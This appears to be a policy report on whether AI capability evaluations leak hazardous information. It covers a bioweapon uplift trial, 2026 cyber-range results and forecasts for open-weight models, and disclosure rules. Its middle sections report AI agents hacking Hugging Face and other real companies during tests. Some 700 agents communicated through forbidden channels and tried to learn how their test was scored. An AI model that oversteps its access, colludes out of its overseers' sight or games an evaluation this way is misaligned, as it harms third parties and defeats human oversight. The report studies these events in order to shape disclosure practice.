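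The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

Participants with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants had to finish the early steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to reappear at every later step. Most likely, the models gave modest help, mainly in getting started.

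The participants' own experience fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Even the top of the interval, applied to the main measure, would raise the success rate from 6.6% to only about 17%, so roughly five in six beginners would still fail. The trial's tasks were separate and simplified, and its laboratory was already built and stocked. A person acting alone would have to build and stock one without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed.

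The trial varied access to the models, not to system cards, so it measures the mosaic effect only indirectly. If a beginner learns from a card only that a model can help, the beginner gains at most the help the model can give. That help seems to have been modest for mid-2025 models and people like these participants.

Neither condition is safe to assume in late 2026. Models have improved a great deal, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. Anthropic's more recent exercises suggest substantial help with planning, but they test only written plans, not laboratory work. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, which thezvi quotes, graders estimated that teams without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce 16 hours of work done with it. They also found that no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

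Some of the relevant readers are trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". A trained scientist can notice a model's errors and already has much of the practical skill that the trial's participants were trying to learn. The trial provides no estimate of how much a model would help such a person.

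### The al-Zawahiri memo

The trial concerns what happens after someone decides to make an attempt. The best-known evidence about the decision itself is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, obtained the computer containing the memo in Kabul in 2001 and published a translation in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

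Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote in a memo that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce from easily available materials.

Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard because he named the warnings as the cause and was writing privately to a colleague, with no public audience to frighten or impress. His reference to repetition also fits Bostrom's point about salience.

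Al-Zawahiri's memo proves less about causes than its wording suggests. He was arguing for a weapons programme, and the enemy's fear was a useful argument whether or not it was the source of the idea. He can hardly have needed American warnings to learn that such weapons existed, because newspapers around the world had covered the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's deadly nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Without the warnings, al-Qaeda might have started later or taken less interest, but the memo cannot show that it would never have started.

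The memo also became famous because the group that wrote it went on to pursue these weapons. Groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing left no comparable document, so it is impossible to tell from one memo how often a warning has this effect. The memo also leaves out the benefits of the warnings, which led governments to spend money on vaccines and disease surveillance.

Al-Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A system card reporting that a model has crossed a threshold could encourage a reader in the same way, particularly when headlines omit the qualifications. The full text is less encouraging because it also describes plans with serious gaps, errors that novices miss and filters that block requests. For this kind of hazard, how a company announces a finding may matter more than whether it publishes another table of scores.

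In the same memo, al-Zawahiri recommended finding a specialist as the fastest and safest way to proceed. The group recruited people with scientific training, but there is no public evidence that it had a usable biological weapon when the invasion of Afghanistan disrupted the work in late 2001.

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance that an attempt succeeds. If warnings doubled the number of attempts and AI raised the chance of success by 40%, the expected number would be 2.8 times as high. The true increase could be smaller, because people who become interested only after reading a warning may be less capable than those already trying. It could be larger if the warning reaches a specialist.

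## Reports on AI hacking ability in 2026

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so a report on a model's hacking ability can describe an attack the model completed rather than help it gave with one. Developers and government institutes published several such reports in 2026, close enough together that a reader could combine them into a forecast.

### From Mythos Preview to Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave the model to 13 large American firms, including Apple and Microsoft, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Such restricted access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before similar models become widely available.

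*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model that month. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

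The range was an easy target because nobody defended it, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The report gives the number of steps but does not explain how to carry them out, although it refers readers to a separate paper with more detail about the range.

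OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. According to gentic.news, AISI's first results showed that it scored 71.4% on expert exercises, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in AISI's earlier report, so a three-point gap between models means little.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed one range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6. If the newer version were only as good as the April one, a gap of three or more completions between them would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed that range, so the improvement was probably real.

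In the May report, AISI also estimated how fast models are improving. It rates each exercise by how long it would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the February trend. AISI could not say by how much, because it had only six exercises of eight hours or longer and both models solved nearly all of them. The estimate has some outside support, since AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from tests of general software work by METR, a research non-profit.

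In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

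Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the software. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about these flaws from its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's score on that set at 39.0%. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

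OpenAI withheld more in its account of the expert assessments. It wrote that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but did not name either product or describe any of the flaws. It promised a system card at launch and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It reported 100% average success on individual exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evading detection, almost the same as the previous model's 51%. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas OpenAI had described the targets that Astra broke into as "hardened". Both findings may be correct for the systems tested, but readers can't compare them without knowing what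 those systems were.

### A forecast from two reports

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI tested two leading open-weight models and compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar scores. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

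The April report shows what Mythos Preview, a closed model, could do on 7 April 2026, and the July report shows that open-weight models have taken 4 to 7 months to match closed ones. A reader who combines the two could conclude that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April results between early August and early November 2026.

This conclusion depends on the gap staying the same size, although it had just narrowed. It also depends on open-weight developers copying a sudden jump as quickly as they copied steadier progress. The July estimate compared open models with closed ones released up to February, before the jump. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done.

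The estimated lag also depends on the type of test. The 4-month figure came from 70 short exercises, while on the ranges the better open model was nearly 7 months behind. AISI considered the range comparison weaker evidence because it had few ranges. But the forecast was about matching April's range result, so November was a more natural guess than August. The forecast also assumes that at least one leading developer will keep publishing its model's parameters, a business decision that can't be predicted from test results.

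A reader could put this together with little skill. AISI wrote that defenders had "a short window to prepare", and MLex's headline, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, makes the same point. An earlier study by the firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, had put open models about 5.7 months behind frontier models. Adding that lag to 7 April gives late September, so the July report mostly corroborated a forecast that was already possible.

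By December a government agency was making the same kind of forecast in public. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used a gap of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models would match Astra "during 2027". Adding that gap to 3 September, when Astra began rolling out, gives January to March 2027.

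### What had happened by December

The first test of the forecast came almost immediately, on 23 July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of a new open-weight model. The developer planned to release the model's parameters by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts.

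| Model | Month of report | Completed runs | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Leading American models | July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| Best open-weight model of June | July | None reported | 11 |
| New open-weight model | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The forecast's accuracy depends on which result counts as a match. The two institutes concluded that the new model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, which is what AISI had said about Mythos Preview in April. By that standard, an open model caught up in less than four months, slightly ahead of the forecast. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one completion from three.

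The gap looks longer when measured by the average number of steps. The new model averaged 17, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That puts it about five months behind, in the middle of AISI's estimate. It was further behind on ExploitBench, where it achieved full control of the software in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

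Later estimates also suggest that open models had not fully caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from several tests. The best open-weight model on the index came out in August, and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

The gap looked smaller in two commercial tests in November. According to a Mediafax report on a WIRED article, the evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate attacks, in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the open-weight model scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the open-weight model and $17 to $46 with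 the OpenAI model.

The Israeli company A Security, which sells AI security tools, ran the other test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company ran its own system with each of seven models on web applications, each containing 14 planted flaws. The two open-weight models found 93% and 86% of the flaws per run, and the best closed model found 86%. But none of the closed models were from Anthropic, and the system gave every model the same 100 leads to check, so the test measured how well the models followed up leads, which is only part of what Mythos Preview had done in April.

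None of these tests repeats the April one, so by December nobody had shown an open-weight model completing The Last Ones as reliably as Mythos Preview. The forecast was about right on when an open-weight model would first complete the range, but probably too early on when one would equal Mythos Preview's ability. It would also have misled anyone who assumed that a model equal to Mythos Preview would be at the frontier, because closed models had improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

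AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and no human defenders. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks without human help.

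### Whom the date helps

The forecast date is targeting information because it tells an attacker without access to Mythos Preview roughly when to expect a free substitute. This helps him little beyond saving him from looking too early, since developers advertise their releases and he can try a new model the day it appears.

Defenders gain more from advance notice than attackers do because their preparations take longer. Suppose a hospital needs five months to replace its oldest systems. If it waits until a capable open model appears, it will be exposed for five months, but if it expects the model in September and starts in April, it will finish in time. An attacker who can download the model has little to prepare. A criminal group deciding whether to hire more people or wait for better software could also use the expected release date, but it would lose little by guessing.

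AISI's July report also named the open models, compared their prices with those of closed models and described how much their safeguards had interfered with testing. These details were more useful to an attacker than the date because they help in choosing a tool. Publishing them probably added little, since anyone could have found the names and prices easily and learned about the safeguards by trying the models. As with SecureBio's index, AISI could have given the trend without the names, but other researchers would then have found the estimate harder to check.

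The gap matters even to organisations that no skilled attacker would bother with, because an attempt can cost very little. A long run on the range cost about $85 with either of two earlier closed models, an estimated $46 with one open model and $1.19 with the other. The cheapest of the four models was also the weakest on the range, but at that price an attacker can afford to fail many times.

### Knowing where to look

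A critic of these reports could argue that even a vague account of a discovery reveals too much, because finding a flaw is the hard part of an attack. Once people know that a certain program contains a serious flaw, they can concentrate their search there.

Public hints about a software flaw's location become less valuable as AI models get cheaper. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, using a model to examine each one costs $2, and turning a flaw into a working exploit costs another $1,000. Examining every file and building the exploit costs $21,000. If a public notice narrows the search to three files, the total falls to $1,006, a saving of about 95%. If examining a file costs one cent instead, the full search costs $100, and the notice saves about 9% of the total. The notice doesn't help someone who depends on a model that can't build the exploit at any price.

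OpenAI's statement that Astra had broken into a hardened browser is among the vaguer disclosures. It doesn't identify the product, and because security researchers have always found flaws in browsers, it does little to narrow the search for the flaw. A notice that identifies the faulty component reveals more, and a published fix reveals the most because it shows which lines of code the developer changed.

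The most direct test of the critic's claim would be to give weaker models the public descriptions of Mythos Preview's discoveries and count how many they could repeat. ExploitBench comes close to this. It gives every model information about the flaw, so any failure happens in the later steps. The new open-weight model took full control in none of the 41 tasks, and even the leading models of July failed about half the time. For those models and that well-protected type of software, knowing about the flaw was not enough on its own.

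Three months later, another experiment had a different result. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between a developer's publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before they send out the update. Ament and colleagues chose a browser with 200 million users and gave an open-weight model fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that succeeded against six recent releases of the browser. Loading a web page was enough to put a user at risk. The computing cost about $1,000.

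The two results are compatible because they involved different models, different flaws and possibly different budgets. In both cases, the public information gave the location and the model had to work out the rest. The open model in July could not do that, while the one in October could, at least for these flaws. By the puzzle-piece principle, a notice with unchanged wording becomes more dangerous as models get better at the remaining steps. Software companies may therefore need to revisit decisions they made years ago about how much detail is safe to publish.

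Astra scored 100% on the old ExploitBench flaws and 39.0% on the new ones. The drop may be evidence of a slower form of the mosaic effect, in which a model in effect collects the published pieces during training, before anyone asks it to attack anything. Astra may have read accounts of the older flaws in this way. The drop doesn't prove this, because OpenAI chose only serious flaws for the second set, and they may be harder to exploit.

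Results from AISI's December range suggest the opposite. The range had no planted route, so nobody could have told the models where to look. The models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, and both Astra models still succeeded in every run they completed, so withholding hints would not have stopped them.

### The case for publishing

Defenders can act on a vague warning more easily than attackers can. An attacker who reads that a model completed 32 steps still has to find a model, a target and a method, while a company can start taking precautions that are mostly the same whichever flaw the attacker would have used. In April, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access control and thorough logging. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, repair flaws "within hours, not days", and treat any risk assessment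 from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Haigh acknowledged none of these steps was new but argued that they had become more urgent. This is a fair account of what the evaluations contribute, because a security manager who has failed for years to get money for upgrades can now point to a government test and a date. But many organisations had ignored the same advice before, and none of these reports measures how many acted on it this time, which weakens the argument.

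The evidence about giving defenders the model itself is better. A study described by Mediafax compared the 13 firms that received Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain fell to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, which were probably more similar to the 13. Anthropic had also chosen the 13, so they may have been unusually well prepared. Even the lower figure suggests a real benefit from access to the model, but publishing test scores would not produce that benefit.

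More discoveries also mean more public notices. On the higher estimate, the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. Each fix protects the people who install it and shows everyone else where the flaw was. Firms can't avoid this by leaving flaws unreported and unrepaired, because someone else could still find and use them, and cheap models make that more likely.

AISI's April report found that Mythos Preview did better the more computing it used. The developer Drew Breunig concluded from this that, to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (quoted in Willison, 2026). A large software company can do that, and its customers share the benefit, but a small volunteer project that many companies depend on may not be able to unless somebody else pays.

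By late October the volume of discoveries had itself become a problem. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, as more people are brought in to repair the internet. That may be right, but overworked teams take longer to install each fix, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw it repairs.

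Software makers can shorten the first part of that delay by publishing a fix only when the update is ready to send out. The experiment by Ament and colleagues suggests that this would be worth doing even if it made them somewhat less open. This change would not help an organisation that takes a month to install the update.

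## Reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two research organisations all published accounts of the intrusion, so readers can check who supplied which facts.

### One intrusion, two sets of records

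Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried them out. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data. It did not know which AI model the agents used.

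OpenAI (2026) answered that question on 21 July. The agents ran on two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and OpenAI said they were looking for the test's solutions. The two accounts were complementary because OpenAI could identify the intruder whose actions Hugging Face knew about.

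The companies had made this connection in private the day before. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that an alert on 19 July had led it to investigate some of its agents, with no sign at first of a link to Hugging Face. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after an intruder in its systems took them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had already been cancelled.

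The matching credentials made a common origin possible, and the other two matches made it much more likely. Hugging Face's public notice included none of the three details, so readers could not have made the connection from it.

### What the later accounts added and corrected

OpenAI updated its first report on 28 July, adding that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release and that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a second, more detailed report at about the same time. Fortune (2026) found evidence in the Hugging Face report for OpenAI's claim that the agents had not been malicious, and quoted one of the report's writers as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

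Two longer reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Account | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | What the intruder reached | Which model was responsible (not yet known) |
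| OpenAI, 21 July | The models and the test they were taking | Earlier warning signs, and messages between agents |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The warning signs, and how the two companies' records matched | The name of one outside service the agents used |
| METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | The number of agents involved and their reasoning | Most of the reasoning word for word, at OpenAI's insistence |

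The most embarrassing additions to the July account were the earlier warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided that they did not need to stop it. The July account said only that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. OpenAI may not have connected the earlier events by then, since its investigation had barely begun. But an overseer would have wanted to know about them, and disclosing them would not have helped an attacker.

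The August reports also revised the account of the agents' motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary motive, but adds that most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed and wrongly believed they needed more.

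This correction affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers better may not be enough. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, so it may help to give agents an acceptable way to give up.

The agreement between the two August reports is weaker evidence than the July match between records that two separate companies had kept, because the August reports are not independent. METR's investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but they worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and their work informed OpenAI's findings.

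The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Under OpenAI's terms, they could not publish non-public information without its consent, but they stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have editorial independence.

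The dates OpenAI chose for the review may matter more than the redactions. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of the warnings the company missed.

### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports what it found. The company began the search on 23 July and examined 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Four of them had hit the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet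 access, but the machines were connected.

All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, which later assessed Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic named Irregular in its announcement, before Meta or Google had said anything publicly. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case at Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

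| Developer | First public account | How the developer heard of the fault | Organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Its own search, 24 July | 3 |
| OpenAI | 4 August | From Irregular, 29 July | 1 |
| Meta | 5 August | From Irregular | 1 |
| Google | 18 September | From Irregular, late July | 3 |

Adding up the last column would probably overcount the victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm's engineers invented a company name for one exercise without realising that it matched a real website, and that models from several customers then attacked that site. Press reports can inflate the count further. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* seems to describe four break-ins, apparently because it treats one case as two.

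Two of the developers said very little. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what its model had done after it reached the internet. Mann supplied some of this information in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing an unnamed source who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

Google commented publicly on its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini had stopped by itself each time, so the safety checks had worked and Google didn't need to announce anything. That is reasonable as a statement about Gemini, but the fault lay in the contractor's setup, and anyone trying to work out how far it had spread needed to know that it was in Google's tests too. If developers publish only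 the cases in which a model behaved badly, the public record will also make models look worse than they are.

Comparing the accounts reveals a disagreement that no single account would show. Irregular writes that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both statements can be true if Irregular means the unlucky company name, which explains only one of Anthropic's incidents. In that case, the open internet connection was a wider problem than Irregular's summary suggests.

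### Who found the common fault

Anthropic found the fault in its own records, not by comparing published reports, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular could look across all its customers' tests, which no single developer could do, and it notified OpenAI two days later. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular credits Anthropic with the discovery.

Publicity about OpenAI's July case still prompted Anthropic to look for problems of its own. The case had a different cause and did not involve a contractor, so it gave no clue to where Anthropic's fault was, but it suggested that test environments in general might be less closed than developers thought. Within a day of looking, Anthropic found a problem that dated back to at least April and that neither it nor the first victims it reached had noticed. An attention hazard works the same way, except that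 the publicity points an attacker, rather than a defender, to an overlooked possibility.

A casual check of the 141,006 runs would probably have missed the six runs, so Anthropic needed a reason to search them all. The six were about one run in 23,500, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them.

Outsiders later benefited from comparing the cases. NPR's reporter called Irregular the "through line" between the Meta and Anthropic cases. Readers could make that connection only because both developers had named the firm. If one had written "a testing partner" instead, its case would have looked like a separate accident. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* shows the limits of such comparisons. In August, its reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other customers, and the firm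 declined to answer. The public learned about Google about six weeks later.

A shared contractor can also lead readers to see a single pattern where there are several. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents overcame controls that were in place, from the configuration errors at Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a third kind of incident. In late July, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test where it had deliberately switched on internet access. OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with that access. Fixing Irregular's setup would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the actions AISI found.

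### What changed

Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement. It disabled the exercise, reviewed its logs and set up a team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment. It also intends to recheck invented company names before each run, because somebody can register a matching website at any time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the firm had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

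Anthropic promised to check its contractors more closely and monitor test records continuously, and it began discussing an outside review with METR. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

Outsiders can't tell how well any of this has worked. The Record quoted a critic who complained that Irregular's post gave no dates for its corrective measures, named nobody responsible for them and contained nothing that "is falsifiable by an outside reader". While its audit was still going on, the firm said that there were no active problems.

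### What an attacker could take from the same reports

The reports on Irregular's tests contain little besides attention information, namely that models can break into real companies with basic techniques. The fault no longer existed by the time anyone could have combined the reports. Even unrepaired, it might have been of little use, because it let models reach the internet but did not obviously let strangers in.

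Comparing the reports shows that one firm, Irregular, handles models from four leading developers, sometimes with their safeguards off. This counts as targeting information because it could interest somebody who wanted to steal access to a model. But Irregular already advertises its work for the leading developers, so the comparison reveals little that wasn't already public.

The most sensitive detail missing from all the developers' accounts is the name of the invented company in the exercise, which looks harmless. The real website that Irregular's models attacked had the same name, so publishing it would have identified the victim. Irregular says that this website lacked several common protections. Anthropic also withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered.

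OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face is more technical than the other developers' accounts, and parts of it come closer to execution information. OpenAI says it had already worked with the maker of the affected software to test the repairs, which protect users who have installed them. Such detail also helps defenders. For example, Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage in Hugging Face's second report to warning rules its customers could switch on.

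Information about a fault remains useful to overseers after the fault has been repaired and attackers have lost interest in it, because legislators still need to know how long it lasted and who failed to check. On 7 August, two days after Meta's statement, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a letter that treated the cases as a problem with testing across the industry and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. A single accident at one company would have been a weaker basis for that demand.

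This balance depends on somebody publishing, and on the fault being repaired first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the Hugging Face case to argue that the United States needs stronger requirements to share information. After they wrote, Google stayed silent for seven weeks, which supports their argument.

A requirement would have to specify which facts to share. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could release the basic facts sooner. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends disclosing enough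 about methods and limitations for an audit, but no instructions that would enable misuse.

In the Irregular cases, a short notice could have given the contractor's name, the month of the test, whether the model had internet access and the date of the repair. From these basic facts, readers would have known in August that Google was affected too, without learning how any model got into a system.

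## Publication rules and whether they count what is already public

The basic facts about the Irregular tests would have been easy to approve for publication, because none of them helped an attacker. Several sets of rules now guide developers in deciding whether to publish details that might help one. A rule accounts for the mosaic effect only if it requires developers to compare a draft with what other people have already published. Neither the three main sets of expert guidance nor the redaction clauses in Californian and European rules clearly require this comparison. A list of questions that American biosecurity advisers drew up in 2007 came closer to requiring it.

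### What the rules compare

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers in its March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It recommends that developers publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. They should share fuller material, such as complete threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), only with trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers. They should disclose specific weaknesses in a model only to people who can act on them.

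The forum lists 18 kinds of information, and for eight of them the right tier may depend on the results of the evaluation in hand. No clause tells developers to weigh those results together with anyone else's reports. Under the provision closest to a test of what is already public, a report should name the model tested if the results would not significantly increase biological risk, "or if the model is already publicly available". This provision concerns access to the model, not knowledge of its weaknesses. The forum's reason is that outside experts can then help reduce the danger. That makes sense when the developer can update the model, but less so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The forum also tells developers not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, so a developer could defend either naming the model or withholding its name.

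Publication rules that depend on test results can also reveal those results. Some experts want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the forum accepts that they may publish less when a model crosses a threshold. Regular readers can then infer from a sparse report that the results were bad. The forum still expects developers to publish the overall level of risk, so a sparse report adds little to what readers know about that, but a missing section could show which test caused the concern.

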